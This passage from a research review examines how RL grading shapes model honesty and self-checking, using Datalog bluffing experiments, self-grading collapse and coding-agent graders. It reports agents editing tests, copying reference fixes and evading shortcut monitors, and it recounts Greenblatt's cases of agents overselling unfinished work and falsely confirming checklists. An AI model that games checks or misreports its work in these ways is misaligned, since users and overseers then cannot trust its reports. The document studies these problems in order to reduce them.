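Most of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs use Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a goal follows from them. Suppose p1 and p2 are facts, p1 and p2 together give p3, and p3 gives p4. Then p4 follows. If the last rule needs p6 instead of p3, p4 no longer follows, because nothing gives p6. A model that answers "derivable" should supply a proof, and one that answers "underivable" should list everything that does follow, with reasons. The researchers use Datalog because a program can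 check both verdicts and they can choose to leave one unchecked.

When the reward was 1 for a valid proof or list and 0 otherwise, the models gave the honest verdict on 90–99.5% of underivable problems throughout training. The other runs also gave a reward of b = 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, which is a bluff when the problem is underivable. Bottman and Oblomkov then varied r, the reward for answering "underivable" with a valid list.

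Since an honest attempt earns an average reward of pr and a bluff earns b, they predicted that honesty would persist when pr/b > 1. This is similar to the rule in *Rate or Fate?*, except that the reward for an unchecked claim replaces the false-positive rate.

A control experiment replaced the checker with a lottery. The lottery rewards the honest verdict with r at random, with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the list is valid. Both rewards have the same expected value at the start of training. The table gives the share of underivable problems that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model answered honestly at the end of its runs. Where there were several runs, it gives each result or the range.

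| pr/b | Honest after training with the checker | Honest after training with the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| No payment for unproved claims | 99% | not run |
| 0.80 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.93 | 35%, 76% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| 1.07 | 94%, 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The model was about 99% honest before reinforcement learning, so training at a ratio of 0.80 removed a habit it already had. Across seven combinations of model and task, no run with a ratio above 1 ended with 20% honesty or less, the level that Bottman and Oblomkov call a collapse. Rewarding unchecked claims therefore did not make honesty collapse as long as the honest answer earned more reward. But at a ratio of 1.25, two coding models still bluffed on more than half of buggy programs when training ended.

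### Why the checker's runs recovered

At a ratio of 0.95, bluffing initially earns slightly more reward than an honest attempt, yet all four runs with the checker ended mostly honest. The model's lists were valid 77.3% of the time and r was 0.737, so an honest attempt earned 0.773 × 0.737 ≈ 0.570 on average, compared with 0.6 for a bluff. Bottman and Oblomkov compute each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's average. In a group of two bluffs and six attempts, the average is about 0.577. A bluff then has an advantage of +0.023 and an attempt has an expected advantage of −0.008, so training on this group makes bluffs more common.

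But the checker rewards only valid lists, so the model also gets better at writing them. Attempts get more reward on average than bluffs once p passes 0.6/0.737, or about 81%. Honesty fell to lows of between 6% and 48% in the four runs, but it had recovered by the time p reached 86–87%, when the average reward for an attempt was about 0.64. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, because attempts have to improve before bluffs replace them.

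The lottery rewards valid and invalid lists alike, so it gives the model no reason to write better ones. In nine matched pairs of runs below the threshold, the model ended up mostly bluffing in all nine lottery runs but stayed honest in five of the nine checker runs. At the end of the checker runs at 0.95, the models' attempts were valid 12 percentage points more often than the original model's. About 11 of those points came from improvement on the same problems rather than from avoiding hard ones.

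These runs are good evidence that accurate grading can protect an honest behavior during training, not only reward it at the start. They also suggest that the incentive to bluff should be strongest on hard problems. Suppose a false pass and a confirmed bug both earn a reward of 1, and the grader misses a share e of bluffs. A bluff then earns e on average, and an honest attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p on average, so honesty earns more when p > e. A model that succeeds in three quarters of its attempts earns more by being honest as long as the grader misses fewer than three quarters of bluffs. On harder problems, where it succeeds in only 20% of attempts, bluffing already earns more if the grader misses a quarter of bluffs.

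### The pull from correct programs

The simple comparison leaves out programs that really are correct. On these, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to answer "correct" on buggy programs too. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition for a training step to make the model more honest:

$$W_t\,(\tilde p\,r - b) > s\,W_o\,c$$

Here p̃ is the success rate, weighted toward buggy programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. W_t and W_o measure how much the model's verdicts vary on buggy and correct programs, respectively, and each is zero when the model always gives the same verdict. On correct programs, the reward for the right answer is c higher than for the wrong one. The term s measures how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, relative to an update on other buggy programs. The researchers estimated s from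 the model's gradients before reinforcement learning and found it close to 1 in every model they measured, so training on either kind of program changes nearly the same tendency. Dividing both sides by W_t b and rearranging gives p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = sW_o c/(W_t b) measures the influence of correct programs.

One run trained a 3-billion-parameter coding model with b = 0.3 and r = 0.51. The success rate p was 73.5%, so pr/b was 1.25, and by the simple comparison honesty should rise. But p̃ was 0.67 and κ was 0.92, which puts p̃r/b at 1.14, below the 1.92 of 1 + κ, so the model should bluff more at first. Before training, it called 66% of buggy programs buggy. That share fell to 26% by step 10 and zero by step 30, then climbed back to 39% by step 100, after the verdicts on correct programs had settled and κ had shrunk. With correct programs left out of the training set, κ was zero and the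 model called every buggy program buggy by step 20, but by step 30 it called every correct program buggy too.

Rewarding a model too much for finding bugs pushes it the other way, toward reporting bugs in correct programs. At pr/b = 2, the coding model recognized correct programs about as often after training as before (79% against 80%). At pr/b = 3, it recognized only 45%. A second coding model fell from 74% to 52%. Counting only the bugs a model admitted would miss this problem and make the model look very honest.

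Since the success rate can rise during training and κ can fall, a developer could start with a generous reward for honesty and reduce it later. Bottman and Oblomkov tried this on a harder set of Datalog problems. A model trained with r = 0.831 and b = 0.6 from the start was only 20–47% honest after 160 steps. They then trained the same starting model first with the reward given only for valid proofs and lists, which raised its success rate from 66% to 77%. After 160 further steps at r = 0.831 and b = 0.6, it was 78–82% honest.

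### Paying for "I don't know"

A third task reverses the roles, so that the unchecked answer is an admission of ignorance. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved grade-school math problems for a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Adding λ to every payoff leaves the advantages unchanged and gives b = λ and r = 1 + λ. The threshold is therefore

$$\lambda^* = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

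With p = 0.701, this threshold penalty is about 2.34. The model output "I don't know" on 1–3% of problems when the penalty was a quarter of the threshold, and on at least 99% when it was four times the threshold, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At 1.25 times the threshold, it still answered 94% of the problems because its accuracy rose quickly enough to make answering worthwhile.

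This confirms a risk in the payoff model, where giving up earns the most reward if the reward for admissions is large enough. The answers here could be graded exactly, so an exact grader doesn't prevent false admissions when the reward for them is too large.

### Bluffing without losing the ability to tell

Models that bluffed on nearly every underivable problem still represented internally whether a problem was derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a simple classifier on the original model's activations to separate the two kinds of problem, then applied it unchanged to the ten models that had collapsed into bluffing. Given one problem of each kind, the classifier ranked them correctly 92–99% of the time. The models had apparently kept most of the information they needed to answer honestly.

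This looks more like a failure to admit errors than a failure to look for them, but the experiment can't settle which it is. The Datalog and coding models began each response with the verdict and wrote any proof, list or counterexample afterward, so they couldn't do any visible checking first. Honesty here means the share of verdicts that are honest, and nobody measured how much effort the models spent on checking.

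Deng and colleagues, cited by Bottman and Oblomkov, found that a code-judging model rewarded only for its verdict favored the more common verdict without testing the program. They therefore give little reward for a verdict that a program is incorrect unless it comes with a counterexample that holds up when the program is run. The finding is close to what the skip-checking argument predicts, although the model was judging somebody else's code.

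The runs also differ from R1-Zero's training in ways that affect the numbers. The models had 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for 30 to 200 steps, and each coding setting had only one run. Standard GRPO also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation, but these runs did not. The researchers calculate that this division would lower the threshold for the model in the table to about pr/b = 0.77, but they haven't tested this.

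### Random and wrong rewards

The lottery removed any reward for better lists. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) removed information about right answers from the whole reward, and some models still improved. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same mathematics problems, once with each of five rewards. Before training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
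|---|---|
| The right answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Most of these gains came from a habit the model already had. Before training, it wrote Python in 65% of its solutions, although it couldn't run code and had to predict the output itself. These solutions were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share of solutions that used Python to 95.6%. Opening every response with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy to 64.4% without training, which supports the view that the choice of method mattered.

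Writing Python helped Qwen2.5-Math only because the model was good at it. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned open model, wrote Python in 98% of its solutions, but those solutions were correct less often than its others. Spurious rewards generally improved Llama and OLMo models little or not at all, and sometimes made them worse. A reward for writing the word "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math, whereas the similar flaw in Egashira and colleagues' grader made accuracy collapse.

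Models can learn from random rewards even though, on average, these rewards favor no answer over any other. Shao, Li and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a token's probability. Suppose the limit is a 20% relative change. Once a token's probability has risen by more than that, GRPO ignores further rewards for it but still applies penalties, which push the probability back down. A token that starts at 90% can't rise by 20%, so it never reaches the upper limit. Clipping therefore favors what the model already tends to write. When the researchers switched clipping off, the steady gain disappeared, though single runs could still improve or get worse by chance.

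Later work mostly narrows the result. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's outputs are. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested another explanation for the gains from random and inverted rewards, that the Qwen models had seen the test problems in pretraining. According to Bottman and Oblomkov's summary, the gains were marginal and unstable on arithmetic problems that could not have leaked. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the models from reasoning to recalling memorized answers. Shao, Li and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On AIME 2025, whose problems were newer than the models' training data, rewarding right answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

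None of this work counted checks, but it weakens a common inference from zero-RL runs, that training with an exact grader is what makes a model check its work more often. GRPO can amplify a common habit with no information about which answers are right, so a run with random rewards would be a useful control. With accurate rewards, the Python habit became more frequent at first, then less frequent as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language. Under random rewards, its frequency kept rising toward 100%. A checking habit that grew only because it was common might likewise keep growing after it stopped helping, and a comparison with random rewards could show this.

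### Proofs and self-assessment

An exact grader for final answers can be a weak grader for reasoning, because faulty steps sometimes lead to the right number. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training data because it had no way to grade them. Its later paper, *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), reports that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and judged flawed proofs to be valid. These models had improved rapidly on problems with exactly checkable answers but had not learned to check proofs reliably.

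DeepSeek responded by training a better grader. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). A model called the verifier then learned to list a proof's problems and predict its score, with a reward of 1 minus the error in the predicted score. But the verifier could invent problems in a flawed proof and still earn the full reward by predicting the score correctly.

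The researchers therefore trained a meta-verifier to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified its score, and made the meta-verifier's rating part of the verifier's reward. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. The meta-verifier supplied these quality ratings, so they aren't an independent measure of the improvement.

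A third role, the generator, writes the proofs. With the verifier as its grader, the generator could repair proofs when the verifier pointed out flaws. But a better grader was not enough to make the generator a good judge of its own work. When the researchers asked it to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao, Luo and colleagues then rewarded the self-assessment as well. Leaving aside a formatting requirement, the generator's reward is

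$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1-|s'-s|)\,m$$

where s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's own score for it, and m is the meta-verification score for the generator's analysis. The table gives some results when m = 1.

| Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

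A model that admits a fatal flaw gets a reward of 0.24 instead of 0, but it gets 1 if it fixes the flaw and recognizes the result as correct. The reward therefore encourages honesty without making it better to give up.

The verifier can also make mistakes. Suppose it gives a fatally flawed proof full marks with probability e and 0 otherwise, and that m = 1 in every case. A generator that claims the proof is perfect gets an average reward of e, while one that admits the flaw gets 0.76e + 0.24(1 − e). Admitting the flaw therefore gets the higher reward whenever e is below one half. Under the plain reward in the payoff model, where an admission gets nothing, claiming the proof is perfect gets the higher reward whenever e is above zero.

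The trained generator's self-assessments were useful. The researchers had it write, assess and revise a proof for each of 31 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad, with up to eight attempts per problem. Its final proofs improved with more attempts. When it chose the best of 32 proofs by its own scores, its choices were clearly better than average. The verifier graded the proofs in both tests, so any flawed proofs it wrongly accepted would have counted as successes.

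Human experts checked the model's proofs on the hardest tests. With a much larger search, which used up to 64 analyses of each proof, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, where the best human score was 90. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof.

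The experiments don't isolate the effect of the self-assessment reward, because DeepSeek also started the generator from the trained verifier's weights in each round. Some of the generator's skill at judging proofs may have come from that earlier training. Still, the results fit the evidence from RISE. The model still assessed its own work poorly when only the work was rewarded, even with a carefully trained grader, and its self-assessment became reliable after the researchers trained and rewarded that skill separately.

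### When a model grades itself

In DeepSeekMath-V2, the generator's score for its own work could raise its reward only if it agreed with the verifier's score. In *Soft-SVeRL*, Dash, Clavier and colleagues tested a riskier arrangement, in which a model's verdict on its own work directly sets its reward. They trained Cohere's Command R7B model to follow instructions with several requirements. Another model turned each instruction into a checklist, and the reward was the share of items that the grader judged satisfied. They measured progress with IFEval, a benchmark with exact automatic checks.

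Suppose a user asks for a numbered list of two mystery books, with authors and reasons, and a particular closing phrase. A response that leaves out only the authors meets four of the five requirements and should earn a reward of 0.8. If the same model also grades the response, it can raise the reward to 1.0 either by adding the authors or by marking that requirement as met without adding them.

| Grader during training | IFEval score |
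|---|---|
| None (before training) | 73.9% |
| The starting model, frozen | almost unchanged |
| GPT-OSS-20B, a separate model | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, a larger separate model | 85.0% |
| Exact automatic checks | 88.9% |

When the model being trained graded its own responses without enough safeguards, it became too permissive, and its IFEval score fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. Training itself could now raise the false-pass rate in the payoff model. This is the clearest case among these experiments of a reward making a model a worse judge of its own work. The model's judgment got worse because approving its own responses increased its reward, not because checking them took effort.

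Dash and colleagues prevented the collapse by also training the model's grading on examples with known labels and on selected responses from its recent training. They took eight votes on each requirement and penalized overly generous grading. The best run reached 77.0% after 100 steps, a small gain. The runs with separate graders lasted 500 steps, so the scores aren't directly comparable.

The scores in the table rise as the grader improves, with the model and instructions held fixed. But they measure how well the model follows instructions, and Dash and colleagues don't report whether it checked its responses more carefully before submitting them when the grader was better.

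## How grading agentic tasks differs from grading mathematics

R1-Zero's mathematics grader only had to compare a final answer with a known one, while a grader for a coding agent has to determine whether a changed program does what someone wanted. The table compares the two settings on five points that affect whether a model benefits from checking its work.

| | R1-Zero on mathematics | Coding agents |
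|---|---|---|
| How the model can check | Re-reads, re-derives or substitutes in its own text | Can also run code and inspect the result |
| What a check uses up | Tokens | Tokens, turns and minutes of running time |
| Grader errors | Few false passes, some false failures | Many of both |
| Written report | None to grade | Usually ungraded |
| How far credit travels | From an answer back through one stretch of reasoning | From a final result back through dozens of actions |

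### Checks, costs and credit

An agent that runs its program gets evidence from outside its own reasoning, whereas R1-Zero could only re-derive a result, which may repeat the original mistake. In the payoff model, this outside evidence should raise d, the chance of catching an error, and lower a, the chance of spoiling sound work. But an agent that misreads a request will probably write tests that share the misreading. Agents also do some checking without running anything. In one training run in *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the share of attempts that reread a file after changing it rose from 73.6% to 98.1%.

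An average attempt in that run took about 15 minutes. A slow check can lower the reward, depending on how training treats an agent that runs out of time or turns. Du and colleagues exclude timeouts from training, so a timeout brings neither reward nor penalty, and they still grade attempts that reach the limit on turns or tokens. *SWE-Master* (2026) describes a harsher rule that gave no reward to attempts that exhausted their budget, even if they had made partial progress. An agent that spent its last turns on testing could therefore lose the whole reward. Training eventually collapsed under this rule, and the developers began grading whatever code existed at the limit.

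GRPO reinforces a whole attempt at once, so a useful test gets the same credit as every other action in the attempt. In the same run by Du and colleagues, the average attempt grew from 47 turns to 83, and from about 43,500 tokens to 90,900. R1-Zero's outputs could also run to tens of thousands of tokens, so length is only part of the difference. Each agentic attempt also takes much longer to produce. In the payoff example, it took about 480 outputs to distinguish the benefit of checking from chance with an exact grader, and about 16,000 with a weak one. At 15 minutes per output, that is roughly 120 hours of agent time with the exact grader and 4,000 with the weak one, though many attempts can run at once.

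Graders in software training typically run tests on the agent's patch (its set of code changes) and never read its closing message, so the reward is the same whether the message falsely claims success or admits failure. Training on tests alone therefore gives the agent no reason to hide a failure or to report one. In the payoff model, an admission replaced the answer, but here the agent can submit a patch it is unsure of and describe its doubts without reducing its reward.

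The incentive changes when the grader scores the report itself, as with agents that write research papers. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems. Developers had released code for 83% of them, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A grader that sees only the paper can easily pass a claim that the experiments don't support.

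### Why intent is hard to grade

*The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) argues that every grader for coding agents is a proxy for what the user intended. People often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Training widens the gap between the grade and that intent, because the model learns to exploit whatever the grader misses. The team wants a grader that is practical to run at training scale, reflects the user's intent, and stays accurate as the model improves. Tests are practical at that scale and fairly hard to exploit, but they cover only a small part of the intent. Language-model judges cover more of it but are easier to exploit. Human experts are reliable, but there aren't enough of them. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) adds that rewards from running code are faithful but often sparse, delayed or resource-intensive.

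The Qwen Team tried four kinds of reward. For bug fixes and similar changes, it used tests taken from the original projects. Some of these tests checked behavior unrelated to the instructions, and some required the output to reproduce a typo. Agents also found shortcuts, such as retrieving an existing solution. The 4.3% of training attempts that did this passed 72.3% of the time, compared with 60.0% for all attempts.

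The team therefore added a monitor that inspects an agent's actions and penalizes shortcuts. Across three benchmarks, 28.6% of attempts passed with a detected shortcut after training without the monitor, compared with 0.6% after training with it. The share that passed with no detected shortcut was 40.2% after training without the monitor and 60.5% after training with it. The same monitor was used to penalize shortcuts and to measure them, so the model may also have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. The team tried to limit this by reviewing new attempts and updating the monitor throughout training.

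A language model graded web pages by scoring their screenshots and source code against a checklist of about 26 items. This judge ranked eight models in much the same order as human annotators did, but its agreement with them on individual comparisons was only 34% to 41%. Reinforcement learning depends on individual scores, so a judge that ranks models well may still be unsuitable for training. In training, models learned to inflate their scores by writing longer and longer code. Results were better with a judge that scored recordings of a program clicking, scrolling and filling in forms on the page.

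For everyday programming, the team used software engineers' replies to a coding assistant as its training signal. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. The team expected a stronger model to exploit a reward model trained on these replies, so it trained the assistant directly on the labeled conversations instead. Discarding the responses that users disliked made the assistant worse, but training it to avoid them raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bug-fixing tasks, to 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for ordinary fine-tuning.

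User feedback can affect an agent's messages as well as its code. On tasks the trained model failed to solve, a model judge rated its communication 26.5% higher than that of the ordinarily fine-tuned model. But users can only object to failures they notice. The labeling rules count it as implicit approval when a user accepts a result and moves on to a new request, so code with a hidden bug can still get a positive label.

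The team used another agent to grade whole programs built from a written specification. This evaluator often read the code without running it, or wrote tests too simple to expose bugs. It sometimes repaired the program it was supposed to grade, or explained away a failing test. Better instructions raised how often it picked the best of up to four programs from 57.9% to 67.4%, but even more detailed instructions lowered this to 59.6%. Even when the strongest model was the evaluator, the programs it rated as passing averaged only 0.615 out of 1 on the original projects' tests. The team used these ratings to select examples for fine-tuning and did not report using them as a reward in reinforcement learning.

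### Errors in training graders

Du and colleagues list the faults they found in their own training setup, with rates from before they added defenses.

| Fault | How often | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agent consults the project's history | 4.6–20.5% | Can pass copied work |
| Agent downloads the reference fix | 1.9% | Can pass copied work |
| Agent edits the tests | 2.4–19.4% | Can pass wrong work |
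| Grader applies the reference fix itself | 2.5% | Passes wrong work |
| Grader needs a network connection | Not measured | Can fail right work |
| Program is only partly built | Not measured | Can fail right work |

The first three rates measure how often the behavior occurred, not how many wrong patches passed because of it. In the Qwen Team's training environment, which already had some defenses, attempts that tampered with tests passed less often than average. When the grader applies the reference fix itself, the reward does not depend on the agent's work, so the agent cannot raise its reward by checking that work.

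False passes and false failures both make checking less valuable because they shrink s − e. But only false passes reward an agent for leaving an error in place, and only they can make withholding a bad patch a worse choice than submitting it. False failures deny reward to sound work and can teach an agent to guess what the tests require.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, measured both kinds of error in SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from open-source projects. The agent sees a description of a problem, called an issue, and its reward depends on hidden tests. SWE-Gym's developers accepted a task if the reference fix passed its tests and the original code failed them. This check doesn't show whether the tests accept other correct fixes or reject wrong ones.

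The researchers had language models flag test requirements that seemed to go beyond the issue. The models then wrote alternative fixes and ran the tests on them. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected a fix the models considered correct. Two of the researchers reviewed 45 flagged requirements without seeing the verdicts and agreed that 33 went beyond what the agent could know, so the true share may be somewhat lower.

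In one task, the issue called for a deprecation warning but didn't specify its wording, while the hidden test required the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight training attempts, every agent added a warning. The two that reproduced the sentence passed, and four others failed only because of the wording. Even a perfect check of the work against the issue would not have revealed this requirement.

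Wrong patches also passed. On tasks that had survived the audit, 26.1% of the distinct passing patches broke something that had worked before, and the researchers could not tell whether another 37.3% were wrong. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong patches that pass, so estimating it also requires the pass rate, which was about half for the starting model on these tasks. Assuming that every failing patch was wrong and that the shares for distinct patches hold for all attempts, the false-pass rate was about 0.21 if the unsettled patches were all correct, or 0.39 if they were all wrong.

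In the payoff example, checking alone lowered expected reward only when the false-pass rate exceeded about 0.84. The example's numbers are invented, but this threshold suggests that tests like these are accurate enough to make checking worthwhile. Checking and then admitting failures stopped raising expected reward at a false-pass rate of about 0.39, the upper end of the estimate. This lower threshold matters only if an agent that admits a failure also withholds its patch.

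Zhang and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on sets of 512 tasks. Training on audited tasks instead of the original ones raised its score by 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The two sets shared only 314 tasks, so the gain may come partly from the replacement tasks. Dropping tasks that the starting model never solved did not produce a similar gain on average.

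A further experiment comes close to the comparison that R1-Zero lacks. The researchers kept the model, the audited tasks and their order the same, but added tests to catch more wrong patches. The new tests covered 143 tasks and caught about a quarter of the false passes in a sample. In two pairs of runs, a model trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than one trained without them, and its benchmark scores did not change detectably.

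If the stricter tests had taught the model to check for broken features, it should have passed them more often. Most false passes remained, but the runs lasted only 80 steps and the researchers didn't count the model's checks, so the result is only weak evidence against the claim that accurate grading teaches checking.

### What the benchmark audits add

Developers use SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro to measure finished models, so faults in these benchmarks don't show what behavior training rewarded. The faults are still relevant because many training tasks also come from past changes to software projects and the tests that accompanied them.

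People had already screened SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. The 59.4% figure isn't an estimate for all tasks, because OpenAI chose tasks with many failures.

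The benchmark also accepts incorrect patches. Zhang and colleagues cite *SWE-ABS* (2026), in which strengthened tests rejected a fifth of the patches that had passed. OpenAI found that the models it tested could reproduce the original fixes, so a model may pass by remembering a fix rather than working it out.

OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro in July 2026, after the best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It found about 30% of the tasks broken, and The Decoder, a technology news site, describes them as too strict, too vague or misleading. Such flaws mostly cause correct solutions to fail. But models can still pass some broken tasks, since even a model that solved every sound task would need to pass about a third of the broken ones to score 80.3%. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

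### Making graders more exact

Hidden tests prevent an agent from tuning its work to the grader's test cases. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained agents that operate a computer through text commands. After each attempt, a checker that the agent couldn't see inspected the final state of the machine.

Hiding the tests also changes which checks raise the reward. An agent that can run the grader's tests can't raise its reward by checking further once they pass. When the tests are hidden, it can raise its reward by checking its work against the whole request, though only for the parts the tests cover. But it can't tell when a hidden test is too strict.

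To reduce this problem, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) wrote the instructions and grader for each task in their benchmark, *Multi-step SWE*, from the same source, such as a programming language's specification and official tests. Agents get some sample checks, but the grader uses mostly different cases. Experienced engineers reviewed all 69 tasks twice, which would be hard to do for the thousands of tasks used in training.

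Developers of training sets rely more on automatic screening. Du and colleagues began with 36,884 candidate tasks and cut them to 22,806 with rules on basic validity, complexity and project variety. They then removed tasks they couldn't run or grade reliably, which left 21,681. Of these, they kept the 2,699 that a model solved one to three times in four attempts.

Screening by pass rate misses many of the errors that affect training, because tasks that are never solved have little influence under GRPO. In Zhang and colleagues' original set, dropping these tasks would have removed 40% of the tasks with overly strict tests, but only 4% of the groups through which those tasks changed the model.

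Some tests contradict the task description outright. Such a test fails all right work and can pass only wrong work, so J is negative and training on it favors wrong work. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) looks for these conflicts by having language models translate the description and the tests separately into a formal language. A proof checker then determines whether any program could satisfy both. Using GPT-5.6 Sol on tasks whose tests the researchers had deliberately corrupted, the system proved 51.1% of the conflicts, wrongly cleared 8.1%, and reached no verdict on 34.9%. No verdict is sometimes the right result, because some descriptions don't determine what the program should do.

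Du and colleagues also protect the grader from the agent by hiding the project's history during the attempt, restricting network access, withholding the tests until grading and undoing any changes to test files. These defenses block known ways to pass without doing the work, but they don't make the tests cover more of what the user wanted. The Qwen Team points out that fixing the underlying cause and merely hiding the symptom can both pass, in which case both earn the same pass-or-fail reward.

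These measures also do not grade whether the agent's closing message is true. An agent that submits a correct patch but falsely claims to have run tests still earns the full reward.

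## Whether agents check their work in practice

Ryan Greenblatt argues in an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research that agents' closing messages are often misleading. He bases this mainly on his own use of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models oversold their work, played down problems, and stopped early while reporting that they had finished. This happened mostly on tasks that were large or difficult, were outside ordinary software engineering, or were hard for a program to grade.

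### Greenblatt's account and the replies

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow operation. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program kept calling the old ones. The agent did not test its changes, though the plan called for it. The project's existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its final report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old functions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, the agent said it had not.

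Greenblatt often got such admissions by asking an agent directly whether it had followed all its instructions. The admissions suggest that the agent could have found the gap earlier, although the question may have prompted it to compare its work with the instructions. He also tried requiring agents to complete a checklist and confirm that they had done so before they could stop, but some gave the confirmation without completing the checklist.

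Greenblatt mainly blames the grading of hard-to-check tasks. He guesses that training rewarded agents for skipping the parts of a task where they might visibly fail, and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. But he isn't sure how much of the problem would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training environments. He also suggests that training may have penalized long attempts, or failed those that outgrew the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. In the payoff model, either practice would raise c, the reward deducted for a check, and a more accurate grader would not remove that deduction.

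Greenblatt, an experienced user, bases the essay on his own observations and gives few counts. He says his tasks are unusually hard to check and that he often runs agents for long periods without supervision. He expects people who work closely with an agent on ordinary programming to see these problems much less. He also gave about a 70% chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year.

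An employee of an AI laboratory did not dispute the essay's particular claims, but replied that it should have acknowledged the good news that current models generally admit mistakes when asked and don't take strategic steps to cover them up. Greenblatt agreed with the first point but was less sure about the second. Another user replied that Opus 4.6 breaks a test several times a week and then calls it a "pre-existing failure", almost never checking whether the test had failed before.

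A reader on Redwood Research's site asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. Greenblatt concedes in the essay that it's unclear which is happening in many of the examples. The distinction matters for the argument that models skip checking because of the reward, since a model that can't recognize its mistakes would leave them in place under any grader.

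### Tests aimed at the grader

*Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes a related habit that Yuqian Fu saw while training and evaluating large coding agents with reinforcement learning. An agent would guess which tests the evaluation would run, write a couple of easy ones, and declare the task done as soon as they passed. It left edge cases untested and never met the actual requirement.

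Fu doesn't consider this reward hacking, because the agent neither tampers with tests nor hard-codes expected answers. The agent checks its work, but only against its guess about the grader. Fu illustrates this with an example from MONA, a Google DeepMind research project. An agent wrote a test checking that a function returns an empty list when given one, and then wrote a function that always returns an empty list. The test is correct and the function passes it, but gives wrong answers on most other inputs. To check the function against the requirement, the agent would have needed to try an ordinary input.

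Predicting an exact grader's verdict is the same as finding out whether the work is right, but a weak grader's verdict can be wrong. If work that had passed only a few easy tests regularly failed the hidden tests, training would discourage agents from stopping there. Agents still stop there, which suggests either that such work usually passed the hidden tests or that agents rarely tried anything more thorough. Fu doesn't report enough about the graders to tell which.

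Fu also describes research by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, on how far models act on their beliefs about what a grader rewards. During one coding run without safety training, the model increasingly did what it believed the grader rewarded, even against the user's intent, and its honesty came to depend more on that belief. This is evidence that reinforcement learning can train a model to satisfy the grader, but it doesn't measure how often the model checked its work.

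Fu gives no rates for the early stopping and says its cause is still unclear. The early stopping tends to get worse as models become larger and more capable, which would be surprising if the only cause were that agents couldn't write better tests. Forcing the agent to continue, or fine-tuning it on better examples, helped a lot.

### What agents' own tests catch

Coding agents run tests before most submissions. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models 280 sequences of 20 requests, based on the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request began a new conversation, but the agent continued from the code it had left after the previous request. Hidden tests then checked both the new and earlier behavior, and the agent never saw the results. Agents ran tests before 97% of their 55,487 submissions, and the model that tested least did so 90%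 of the time.

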